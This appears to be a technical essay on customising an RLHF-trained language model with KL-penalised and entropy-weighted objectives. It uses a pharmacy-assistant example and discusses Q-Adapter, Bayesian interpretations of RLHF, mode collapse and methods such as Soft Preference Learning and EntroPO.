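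Adamczyk and colleagues had already proved the case with $\lambda=1$ and equal entropy weights. They considered an agent that has solved one task and then receives a different reward. The agent can solve the new task by maximising the new reward minus the old one, with a KL penalty for diverging from the old solution. If the old reward is $r_1$ and the new one is $r_1+r_2$, the difference is $r_2$, so $r_1$ is not needed.

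Their result also explains what happens when a model goes through RLHF twice. In the earlier case, a first round with a KL weight of 0.5 moved the assistant from 60% "Yes" to 80%. If the chain then runs a second round with the same KL weight, using this assistant as the reference and a new reward of 1 for "Ask", the optimal model will say "Ask" 65% of the time. A single round from the first reference model on the sum of both rewards would give the same result.

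### The dispute over Q-Adapter

Li and colleagues present their objective as different from KL-penalised training. They expand the KL penalty into a $\log\pi_1$ term and an entropy term, and say "the only difference" is that their objective uses $r_1$ instead of $\log\pi_1$. They use this difference to explain why the KL-penalised methods forgot more in their experiments. A year later, in work on customising simulated robots, Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, showing that the KL-penalised objective is a special case of the customisation objective.

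I think Wang and colleagues are right. The difference Li and colleagues describe exists at individual tokens, as the first table shows for "Yes", but it cancels over a complete answer. Most of the argument is in the appendix of Li and colleagues' paper. To prove that their learning rule converges, they add $\lambda\alpha_1\log\pi_1$ to both sides of it and obtain ordinary soft Q-learning on the reward $r_2+\lambda\alpha_1\log\pi_1$. If $\lambda\alpha_1=\tilde\alpha$, this is the reward they attribute to KL-penalised methods.

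The distinction between the two approaches comes from Li, Tang and colleagues, who contrasted residual Q-learning with the heuristic KL penalties of earlier methods. The heuristic and their objective are the same when the entropy and retention weights are equal. Deriving the objective from a sum of rewards is still useful because it explains what the KL weight means and allows the two weights to differ.

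If Q-Adapter still forgot less than KL-penalised training at equal weights, the cause would have to lie outside the ideal objective. The difference could not be explained by the original model being suboptimal for its developer's reward, even if $r_1$ and $\log\pi_1$ then favoured different answers. Q-Adapter never computes $r_1$ and uses $\log\pi_1$ just as the KL penalty does, so it can't recover anything that the penalty misses.

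Another possibility is limited data. Li and colleagues argue that KL-penalised methods optimise the $\log\pi_1$ term on a limited number of training samples, so the model can still forget on other inputs. Q-Adapter has the same problem because it trains on the contexts in the same preference pairs. The soft values also cancel in its training loss. At equal weights, the part of the loss that fits the preference pairs is the DPO loss, written in terms of a different network output. Limited data could still explain a difference between Q-Adapter and PPO, which first fits a reward model and then generates new answers to train on.

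How the model is built could matter more. Li and colleagues emphasise that Q-Adapter keeps the original model intact and uses it whenever generating text. But at the retention weight they mostly used, 0.01, the frozen model's log-probabilities barely affect the choice of token.

Their code suggests that the original model's influence comes mainly through the adapter. The adapter's output is the output of the whole original network with the LoRA layers switched on, so it starts out as the original model's own logits. Adding the frozen model's log-probabilities at a weight of 0.01 means that, at the start of training, every original log-probability is multiplied by 1.01 and the result is renormalised. About 99% of the original model's influence at that point therefore comes through the adapter's output, which training can change. A DPO model with LoRA layers also starts from the original model,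 but training can change all of that influence.

Q-Adapter and DPO also differ in optimisation. Q-Adapter's loss penalises large values of $r_2$, and DPO's doesn't. Li and colleagues found that this penalty made training more stable and raised scores on a test of general knowledge. They ran DPO with the default settings of a public software library. A comparison of the two methods therefore changes several things at once.

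The published comparison didn't use equal weights either. With $\alpha_0=0.01$ and $\tilde\alpha=1$, Q-Adapter's objective is

$$r_2-0.01\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)+0.99\,\mathcal H(\pi),$$

which is a long way from the DPO objective. But this makes their explanation less plausible, because a KL weight of 0.01 is weak protection for the original behaviour, and a large entropy bonus pulls the model towards random text. If Q-Adapter retains more than DPO with these settings, I would look first at the starting point, the penalty on $r_2$ and the amount of training.

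### When the original model isn't optimal

The replacement assumes that the original model is exactly optimal in every context. No real model is exactly optimal for the reward its developer intended, but the algebra still holds because every model is optimal for *some* reward, which may differ from the intended one. Adamczyk and colleagues cite a theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showing that, for any policy that gives every action a positive probability and any choice of soft values, exactly one reward makes both optimal.

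This can change the result a lot. Suppose the developer's reward favoured "Yes" by 3. With $\alpha_1=1$, an optimal model would answer "Yes" 95% of the time, but training stopped at 80%. The pharmacists' new reward favours "Ask" by 2. The sum of the two real rewards still favours "Yes" by 1, so with $\lambda$ and $\tilde\alpha$ both at 1, the best customised model would answer "Yes" 73% of the time. But the assistant's log-probabilities favour "Yes" by only 1.39. If they replace the developer's reward, the best customised model answers "Yes" just 35% of the time.

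The error is likely to be worst for text that the original model almost never writes. RLHF adjusts a model mainly on the answers it generates, so it would not have corrected the relative probabilities of a phrase the model writes once in a million answers and one it writes once in a billion. The log-probabilities of these phrases differ by 6.9. At $\alpha_0=1$, a new reward would have to favour the rarer phrase by 6.9 to cancel this difference, which under the Bradley-Terry model means people choose it 99.9% of the time. At $\alpha_0=0.01$, it would have to favour the phrase by only 0.07. A small retention weight therefore reduces the effect of unreliable probabilities, but it also preserves less of the original behaviour.

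Errors can also add up over an answer's tokens, as in the earlier bound for recovered rewards. If an answer has 500 tokens and each log-probability is off by up to 0.01, the replacement can change a model's score by at most 5 at $\alpha_0=1$ and at most 0.05 at $\alpha_0=0.01$.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the link between probability and reward more directly. If a model is optimal, the answer with the highest log-probability also has the highest reward, including the part of the reward that comes from the reference model. Searching for more probable answers should then find better ones. They used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then generated summaries with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries that people had preferred. Keeping five partial answers raised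 the win rate by 10–15% over keeping one, but with more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. Log-probability was therefore a useful proxy for quality up to a point, but became unreliable when the search optimised it more strongly. Customisation also optimises the original model's log-probabilities, though the entropy term keeps it from simply choosing the most probable answer.

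### When the probabilities don't have the right form

The replacement also assumes that the original model balances reward against entropy. If a developer maximised reward alone, the optimal assistant would always say "Yes", whether "Yes" was better by 0.1 or by 10, so its probabilities wouldn't show the size of the difference. A real training run would stop before the probability reached 100%, but the remaining uncertainty would depend partly on how long the developer trained the model. The chain could still compute $\log\pi_1$ and use it to preserve the assistant's behaviour, but couldn't interpret it as the developer's reward.

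The chain should take $\log\pi_1$ from the model's unsharpened probabilities. Many applications sharpen the probabilities before picking a token, by dividing the logits by a *temperature* below 1. A different $\alpha_0$ can't correct for this, because the sharpening happens separately at each token. In the example with three answers, "Yes, usually" and "Ask us" have the same reward and the same probability, 21%, but at a temperature of 0.5 their probabilities become 11% and 7%. The chain should also avoid the common practice of setting the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero, since the logarithm of zero would make the penalty for those tokens infinite.

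The soft values may also fail to cancel if the chain changes the assistant's setting. Suppose the chain cuts answers off after 100 tokens, although the developer allowed 1,000. The context at the cut-off still has a soft value under the original model, so the unfinished answer is rewarded for an ending it never reaches. In the same example, an answer cut off after "Yes" has a log-probability of −0.24, higher than that of any of the three complete answers.

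Longer conversations raise a similar problem because the customer's next message is part of the environment, which makes the next context uncertain. The soft values still cancel on average if the chain's customers respond as the people or programs in the original training did. If they respond differently, the original model's probabilities correspond to another reward. In Adamczyk and colleagues' formula, this new reward is the old one plus the discounted difference between the next context's expected soft value in the old environment and in the new one. The chain can't compute this correction, because the original model's probabilities don't determine its soft values. The problem doesn't arise for single answers, since adding a token to a text works the same way in every environment.

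### Other ways of combining two rewards

An old reward and a new one can be combined in ways other than a sum. The chain might prefer to maximise the *lower* of the two, so that an answer has to do well on both. Adamczyk and colleagues also cover such cases, allowing any bounded function of the rewards from several tasks that an agent has already solved. They apply the same function to the tasks' soft Q-functions to get a first guess, and then learn a correction to it. They tried this in a maze where one task was to reach the left wall and the other was to reach the bottom wall. When they combined the tasks by taking the higher of the two rewards, the first guess was close to the optimum, and the correction took far fewer iterations to learn than a solution from scratch.

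But their general formula for the correction includes the original rewards themselves. The original model's probabilities are enough if the function only multiplies $r_1$ by a weight, because the reward then drops out, but it doesn't drop out if the function takes the lower of two rewards. In the example with three answers and $\alpha_1=1$, if the new reward is 0 for "Yes, always" and 1.5 for "Ask us", the lower of the two rewards is 0 and 1 respectively, so "Ask us" is better. If the chain used log-probabilities in place of the original reward, the lower numbers would be −0.55 and −1.55, and "Yes, always" would come out ahead. To get the right order, the chain would need the constant of 2.55 that separates the reward from the log-probability.

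## What the optimal customised model keeps and what it changes

After replacing the original reward with $\alpha_0\log\pi_1$, we can write a formula for the model that maximises the pharmacy chain's objective. The formula shows which of the downloaded assistant's behaviours customisation keeps and how much it changes the others.

### The optimum over whole answers

Without discounting, the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. The expected entropies of the token choices likewise add up to the entropy of the answer. Apart from a constant, the objective for one prompt $x$ is therefore

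$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r_2(x,y)+\alpha_0\log\pi_1(y\mid x)-\tilde\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The probabilities also have to add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves the KL-penalised case with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising under such a constraint, and the same steps work with two separate weights. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero gives

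$$r_2(x,y)+\alpha_0\log\pi_1(y\mid x)-\tilde\alpha\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)+1\big)+\mu=0,$$

where the multiplier $\mu$ is the same for every answer. Solving for $\log\pi$ and exponentiating gives the optimal customised model:

$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_1(y\mid x)^{\alpha_0/\tilde\alpha}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_2(x,y)}{\tilde\alpha}\Big).$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution is unique because the objective is strictly concave in the probabilities.

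The optimal model takes the original probabilities, raises them to the power $\alpha_0/\tilde\alpha$, and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the new reward. When the two weights are equal, the power is 1 and the result is the RLHF solution, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls the "reward-tilted reference".

The formula also determines each token's probability. This equals the total probability of all answers that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all answers that begin with the text so far.

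### Three answers to one question

Suppose a customer asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood-pressure tablets. The assistant answers "Yes" with probability 0.6, "Yes, but check" with probability 0.3 and "Ask first" with probability 0.1. The pharmacists' reward for these answers is 0, 1 and 2 respectively, so under the Bradley-Terry model the pharmacists would choose "Ask first" over "Yes" 88% of the time. The entropy weight $\tilde\alpha$ is 1 throughout.

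| Model | "Yes" | "Yes, but check" | "Ask first" | Average $r_2$ | Average $\log\pi_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| $\alpha_0=2$ | 53% | 36% | 11% | 0.58 | −0.96 |
| $\alpha_0=1$ | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | −1.39 |
| $\alpha_0=0.5$ | 17% | 32% | 51% | 1.34 | −1.65 |
| $\alpha_0=0.01$ | 9% | 25% | 66% | 1.57 | −1.87 |

For $\alpha_0=1$, the three numerators are $0.6$, $0.3e=0.815$ and $0.1e^2=0.739$. Dividing each by their sum, 2.154, gives the percentages in the table.

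The last row uses the weights from most of Li and colleagues' experiments. Its percentages are almost the same as the 9%, 24% and 67% we would get by ignoring the original model altogether.

A larger retention weight doesn't always bring the model closer to the original. At $\alpha_0=3$, the customised assistant would say "Yes" 73% of the time, compared with 60% for the original, even though the pharmacists like that answer least. The original reward favours "Yes", but the original model's entropy term limited how often it gave that answer. The chain has to raise the retention and entropy weights together to approach the original probabilities.

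### Odds between equally good answers

If the pharmacists are indifferent between two answers $y$ and $y'$, the exponential factors cancel:

$$\frac{\tilde\pi(y\mid x)}{\tilde\pi(y'\mid x)}=\left(\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y'\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha_0/\tilde\alpha}.$$

The original assistant is 6 times as likely to answer "Yes" as "Ask first". If the pharmacists had given both answers the same reward, these 6 to 1 odds would stay the same if $\alpha_0$ equalled $\tilde\alpha$. They would shrink to about 2.4 to 1 if $\alpha_0$ were half of $\tilde\alpha$, and grow to 36 to 1 if it were twice $\tilde\alpha$. If $\alpha_0$ were 0.01 times $\tilde\alpha$, odds of a million to one would shrink to about 1.15 to 1.

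The case of equal weights explains how a KL penalty keeps text natural. The blog version of Korbak's paper *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* describes a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Without a penalty, training drove it to mention Paris as often as possible, although a single mention earned the full reward. With a KL penalty, the optimal model would write about Paris more often, but the relative probabilities of different sentences about Paris would stay the same.

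Because the optimal model keeps the original odds between equally rewarded answers, it also keeps the original model's narrowness. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the variety lost after reinforcement learning is due to the objective itself and would be lost even with perfect optimisation. On a mathematics problem, every correct solution typically earns the same reward, so a rare correct method stays rare relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering the KL weight doesn't help the rare method catch up. A lower weight does magnify small differences in reward. At a weight of 0.001, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly proves that, for a simple training algorithm with a KL penalty,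 the equally rewarded best answers keep their initial proportions if training converges.

GX-Chen and colleagues remedy this by adding extra reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives. In the pharmacy example, if the pharmacists liked "Yes" and "Ask first" equally, a bonus of $\log 6=1.79$ for "Ask first" would make the two equally likely at weights of 1. In their experiments, such bonuses made the outputs of language models and a molecule-design model more varied without lowering quality.

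The same advice can be worded in many ways. This makes no difference when the weights are equal, because the probabilities of the wordings add up, but it can matter a great deal when the weights are unequal. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either of two pieces of advice, one with a single wording and the other with 100 equally likely wordings. At a ratio of one half, the second becomes ten times as likely as the first, even if the pharmacists have no preference between them.

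### Questions the new preferences don't touch

If the new reward is the same for every answer to a prompt, it drops out of the formula, and with equal weights the optimal customised model answers exactly as the original did. For example, the pharmacists may have no view on how the assistant should explain the storage of eye drops, so those answers should stay the same. Unequal weights would change the probabilities even then. If the pharmacists had been indifferent among the three answers about ibuprofen, $\alpha_0=0.5$ would still have moved the probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to 47%, 33% and 19%.

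This is a property of the optimum, and real training can still cause forgetting on such questions.

### Answers the original model never gives

For any positive $\alpha_0$, an answer with zero probability under the original model keeps zero probability, whatever its new reward. Language models almost never assign exactly zero, but a tiny probability is also hard to raise. Suppose the chain has just started a home-delivery service, and the original assistant might describe it accurately with probability $10^{-30}$. With both weights at 1, that description would need a reward about 69 higher than a typical answer's to become equally likely. Preference training with these weights can change how often the assistant gives the answers it already produces, but the chain should supply new facts some other way, such as in the prompt.

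The same limit applies to skills. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses models that must find a path through a network of points. In this task, a KL penalty preserves variety but holds the model back if the original model gives a valid next step a low probability. The paper offers this as the reason some researchers find that the penalty helps and others that it hurts.

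*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found both effects in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, the original model's answers were already varied, scoring 0.91 on the paper's measure of diversity. With a KL weight of 0.3, the trained model scored 0.93 and found a correct answer within eight attempts on 83% of problems. On another task, MathIR, the same weight gave a success rate of 21%, compared with 82% for a method that rehearses correct solutions found during training.

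The formula suggests how this can happen. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, training with a KL weight of 0.3 can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most $e^{1/0.3}\approx 28$. A model that starts with 0.1% of its attempts correct would end with 2.7% correct, however long it trained.

### A limit on the total change

With equal weights, the chain can also bound how far the best model moves. The untouched original is one of the candidates. Its KL penalty is zero, so it scores its average new reward and nothing else. The optimal model has to score at least as well:

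$$\mathbb E_{\tilde\pi}[r_2]-\tilde\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi_1}[r_2].$$

Rearranging gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E_{\tilde\pi}[r_2]-\mathbb E_{\pi_1}[r_2]}{\tilde\alpha}.$$

The improvement in the average new reward limits how far the customised model can diverge from the original. In the table, the average new reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06 at $\alpha_0=1$, so the divergence can be at most 0.56, and the measured value is 0.30.

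We can find the gap exactly with an identity that Korbak and colleagues use in their paper on distribution matching. Any candidate $\pi$ falls short of the best achievable score by $\tilde\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi)$. Taking the original model as the candidate turns the inequality into

$$\frac{\mathbb E_{\tilde\pi}[r_2]-\mathbb E_{\pi_1}[r_2]}{\tilde\alpha}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\tilde\pi).$$

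In the example, the two divergences are 0.30 and 0.27. When the change is small, they are nearly equal, so the real divergence is about half the bound.

The change in any single answer's probability is also limited. If the new reward varies by at most 2 between answers to a prompt, and both weights are 1, no answer can become more than $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely as before, or less than 1/7.4 as likely. A dangerous reply that the original assistant gave once in a million times would stay below eight in a million, even if the new reward mistakenly favoured it. These limits may not hold for a learned reward, because it may vary by more than 2.

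Neither limit holds when the weights are unequal. When the pharmacists were indifferent among all three answers and $\alpha_0$ was 0.5, the new reward didn't improve, yet the probabilities changed, with a KL divergence of 0.05.

### The original reward can fall

The customised model maximises a sum, so it will give up some of the original reward for a larger gain in the new one. The last column of the table shows this loss, because the average log-probability equals the average original reward up to scale and a constant. At $\alpha_0=1$, the average log-probability falls by 0.49. If $\lambda$ and $\alpha_1$ are also 1, the assistant loses 0.49 of the original reward and gains 0.56 of the new one and 0.19 in entropy. The objective guarantees only that the weighted gains are at least as large as the weighted loss.

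The two rewards don't always conflict. If the pharmacists had ranked the three answers in the reverse order, with "Yes" on top, the average original reward would have risen by 0.25. This increase would have been possible because the original model traded some reward for higher entropy.

Li and colleagues illustrate a partial conflict using the example of a user who asks how to log into a neighbour's WiFi. The original helpful model suggests asking for the password or using a hacking app. The customised model still suggests asking for the password but advises against hacking. It is less helpful in the narrow sense, but anyone who wanted a harmless assistant would accept that loss.

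A good customised model can lose a large share of its original reward. Wang and colleagues took a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to move forwards, and added a reward for moving sideways. They also trained a second robot directly on the sum of the two true rewards, as an upper limit for customisation. This second robot's forward reward was about 3,540, compared with 4,580 for the original, while its sideways reward was 2,640, compared with 290. A good solution therefore gave up roughly a quarter of the forward reward.

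The robot that Wang and colleagues customised without access to the original reward kept only 1,340 of its forward reward. Its total reward was lower than that of the robot trained on the true sum, so much of this extra loss was avoidable. A version with an ordinary KL penalty kept 370. The researchers attribute that result to an original policy that didn't meet the theory's assumptions.

### Faults survive along with merits

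The formula does not distinguish good habits from bad ones. Suppose the assistant invents a dosage in 10% of its answers about a certain medicine, and the pharmacists' comparisons are only about tone. The new reward is the same whether the dosage is right or wrong, so with equal weights the optimal customised assistant will be politer but will still invent 10% of its dosages. Doubling the retention weight raises the odds of a correct dosage from 9:1 to 81:1, which reduces invented dosages to about 1%. This helps only because the assistant was usually right. If it had been wrong 90% of the time, the same change would have made it wrong about 99% of the time.

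Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to KL penalties for this reason. They show that the reference model passes on its bias even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, and the reference model favours apples by 4 to 1. With a KL weight of 1, the trained model will favour apples about 90% of the time. In the extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability, and the minority's preference disappears from the trained model's answers.

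In many pairs of answers sampled from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta, the reference model gave nearly all the probability to one answer, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. One cause may be length, since twenty extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make an answer about a million times less likely. If so, the finding is less alarming than it looks, because a long answer usually has many near-equivalents and a customer doesn't care which of them appears.

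Xiao and colleagues remove the pull towards the reference model for all answers that are reasonably likely under that model, and their trained models then matched the reward model's preferences more closely. Whether a customiser should want this depends on where the reference model's leanings came from. Xiao and colleagues assume that the reference model is not yet aligned with human preferences, so they treat its leanings as a distortion. The pharmacy chain, however, has downloaded an assistant that somebody trained with care, and its leanings are partly what the chain wants to keep.

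### Requirements without exceptions

The chain may want to rule out some answers entirely, but no finite reward can do this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the optimal model under a KL penalty does too. The paper presents this as a protection against collapse onto a few answers, but it also keeps forbidden answers possible.

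A large penalty can still make invented dosages rare. With both weights at 1, a penalty of 3 reduces them from 10% to 0.55%, and reducing them to one in a million requires a penalty of 11.6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a penalty of 11.6 corresponds to pharmacists choosing the invented dosage about nine times in a million comparisons, which is too rare to measure with any realistic set of preference pairs. The chain could instead lower both weights, which would increase the effect of every penalty, but this would also magnify all the pharmacists' mild preferences.

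*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes a cleaner way to state such a rule, which is to multiply the original probabilities by 0 for forbidden answers and by 1 for all others, then rescale. If the chain banned a plain "Yes" and had no other preference, "Yes, but check" would have a probability of 75% and "Ask first" 25%, the same 3 to 1 ratio as before. The simplest way for the chain to apply the rule is to check each answer against a list of approved dosages, discard any that fail and ask the model to try again. This filter is only as reliable as the check, but it doesn't depend on how strongly the pharmacists expressed themselves.

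Requirements about proportions are also hard to express as a reward. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that should mention women in half of its texts. No single text can satisfy or break this rule, so a reward for single texts can't state it directly. A KL penalty still makes it possible to reach the target indirectly. If the original model mentions women in 20% of its texts, a bonus of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ for texts that do so, with a KL weight of 1, raises the share to exactly 50%. But the right bonus depends on the original share, so it would differ from prompt to prompt.

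### Customisation as Bayesian updating

The title of Korbak, Perez and Buckley's paper comes from the similarity between the formula with equal weights and Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, which represents beliefs about what a good answer looks like before anyone consults the pharmacists. The factor $\exp(r_2/\tilde\alpha)$ is the likelihood of the new evidence, and the customised model is the posterior.

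The reward is assumed never to be positive, so that the likelihood is a valid probability. Subtracting 2 from each reward in the pharmacy example achieves this without changing the optimum. The likelihoods are then $e^{-2}=0.14$, $e^{-1}=0.37$ and 1. If a pharmacist reviewed drafts from the original assistant and approved "Yes" 14% of the time, "Yes, but check" 37% of the time and "Ask first" always, the three answers would make up 28%, 38% and 34% of the approved drafts. These are the same percentages as in the row for $\alpha_0=1$.

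The chain could therefore reproduce the optimal model without any training, by generating drafts until the pharmacist approves one. The pharmacist would approve 29% of drafts, so this would take three or four on average. When answers are long and rewards differ greatly, the approval rate can be so low that training is the practical choice. In Bayesian terms, RLHF with a KL penalty is *variational inference*, which searches the models that a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

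The weights also have a Bayesian meaning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a weak penalty corresponds to treating the evidence as close to certain, and a strong one to making a modest update. If $\alpha_0$ and $\tilde\alpha$ differ, the prior is raised to the power $\alpha_0/\tilde\alpha$. When this ratio is one half, the original model's log-odds count for half as much as they would in an ordinary Bayesian update.

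According to Korbak, Perez and Buckley, this view has the practical benefit of separating the choice of a target from the attempt to reach it. Either can fail without the other. If the customised assistant still invents dosages because nobody's preferences covered them, the target is wrong and more training won't help. If it gets worse at explaining eye drops, even though the weights are equal and the pharmacists have no view on the matter, the target is fine but training has failed to reach it.

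They also acknowledge that this view gives little help in choosing the weights and doesn't yet explain why the average reward during RLHF rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula partly explains this. If the rewards of the original model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal model at any KL weight improves the average reward by exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. But this result compares optimal models at different weights, while a training run passes through models that aren't optimal for any weight.

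A commenter on the blog version raised a more basic objection, arguing that the best action is usually not random, that staying close to the original model is a hack, and that anyone who wants variety should reward it. Another replied that people may never be able to give good enough feedback on hard questions, and that staying close to existing text would then protect the model from optimising for bad feedback.

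The pharmacy chain has reason to consider both. If "Ask first" really is the best reply about ibuprofen, nobody benefits from an assistant that says "Yes" 28% of the time. Lowering both weights to 0.1 would make it say "Ask first" more than 99.9% of the time, but would also make every error in the learned reward count ten times as much relative to the original model's judgement.

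## Setting the entropy weight apart from the retention weight

With equal weights, the pharmacy chain has a single number to adjust, the KL weight. That number controls how strongly the original model holds the new one back, and it also affects how varied the answers are. In the ibuprofen example, the two don't move together:

| KL weight | "Yes" | "Yes, but check" | "Ask first" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
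| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.09 |
| 2 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 1.05 |
| Untouched original | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |

Raising the KL weight first spreads the answers out and then narrows them again, because the original model favours "Yes". *MGE-PO* (2026), which weights KL penalties by entropy in mathematical reasoning, makes the more general point that a larger KL weight does not necessarily raise entropy.

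The chain gets a second control by setting the entropy weight $\tilde\alpha$ and the retention weight $\alpha_0$ separately. In the optimal model, the original model's probabilities are raised to the power $\alpha_0/\tilde\alpha$, and the new reward is divided by $\tilde\alpha$. Changing $\alpha_0$ alone changes only the original model's influence. Raising $\tilde\alpha$ alone flattens the output distribution by weakening the influence of both the original model and the pharmacists' preferences.

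### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, separate the two weights because they think the KL penalty suppresses minority views. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer to another and the reference model has no preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the trained model favours the majority's answer by odds of $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1, where $\beta$ is the KL weight. At a typical $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds are about a million to one.

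Their method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into its two parts. In the symbols used here, it maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r_2(x,y)]+\tilde\alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi)-\alpha_0\,\mathcal H(\pi,\pi_1),$$

where the cross-entropy $\mathcal H(\pi,\pi_1)$ is the average of $-\log\pi_1$ over the new model's answers. This is the customisation objective again, without the constant. Its optimum contains people's preferences raised to the power $1/\tilde\alpha$, so an entropy weight of 1 reproduces them in proportion, apart from the reference model's pull. Q-Adapter mostly uses that entropy weight. In the ibuprofen example its settings give "Ask first" 66% of the time, almost exactly the share of pharmacists who would pick it as the best of the three.

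Proportional answers make sense for a question about how to reduce income inequality, one of Slocum and colleagues' examples. They are a strange goal for drug interactions, where the minority of pharmacists may be wrong. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in the preference data they used, where raters disagree 37% of the time, probably in large part because of noise. When disagreement comes from noise, sharpening the majority's choice works like taking a vote.

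They trained the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct with LoRA on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They held $\alpha_0$ at 0.1 and raised $\tilde\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1.1, then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. On all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher sampling temperature. On six of the nine, it beat every sampling method they tried, including ones that cut off unlikely tokens.

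Variety also helped with hard mathematics problems when the model could try many times. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO and needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The difference arises because, if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. With 128 attempts, raising $p$ from 0.1% to 0.2% increases that chance from 12% to 23%, while lowering $p$ from 50% to 40% makes no visible difference. A pharmacy customer gets one answer and has no way of testing 128, so this benefit wouldn't carry over to the chain's assistant.

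### Coding agents

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, apply the idea to agents that repair software over many turns, running commands and reading the results. Their method, EntroPO, adds an entropy bonus to the usual KL-penalised objective:

$$\mathbb E\big[r-\gamma_{\mathrm{KL}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\eta\,\mathcal H(\pi)\big].$$

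The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, so the total entropy weight is $\tilde\alpha=\gamma_{\mathrm{KL}}+\eta$, while $\alpha_0=\gamma_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The optimum has the same form as before. The soft values still cancel over many turns because the same command in the same state always gives the same result.

Yu and colleagues set the entropy weight to 0.11 and the retention weight to 0.1, which gives an exponent of 0.91. This small departure from DPO can have a large effect on repair sessions, which can run to thousands of tokens. If one successful session is $10^{50}$ times less likely than another under the reference model, this exponent raises the rare session's probability relative to the common one by a factor of about 35,000.

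A session counted as preferred if its final code passed the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% after imitating successful sessions and 49.8% after further training with the DPO version of EntroPO. Running 16 attempts and selecting one raised this to 57.7%. Much of that total comes from preference training and the selector, so a comparison with the same multi-turn DPO without the extra entropy term better isolates that term's effect. EntroPO did better at every number of attempts, and the gap widened as the attempts increased. In a separate test on a smaller model, the average similarity between sessions on the same issue fell from 0.91 to 0.86.

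The additional boost depends only on how unlikely a session was under the reference model, so rare failures get it too, although Yu and colleagues describe the method as promoting diversity specifically among correct solutions. Only the reward separates success from failure, and at these weights it multiplies the odds of a passing session by about 8,900.

### Maximising entropy under constraints

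Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, start from the opposite end. They maximise entropy, on condition that the average reward is at least as high as an RLHF-trained model's and the KL divergence from the reference is no greater. With a multiplier $\mu_1$ for the reward constraint and $\mu_2$ for the divergence, they obtain

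$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\mu_2/(\mu_2+1)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_2+1}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

This corresponds to an entropy weight of $(\mu_2+1)/\mu_1$ and a retention weight of $\mu_2/\mu_1$. The exponent on the reference model is always below 1, so the constraints can flatten that model but never sharpen it.

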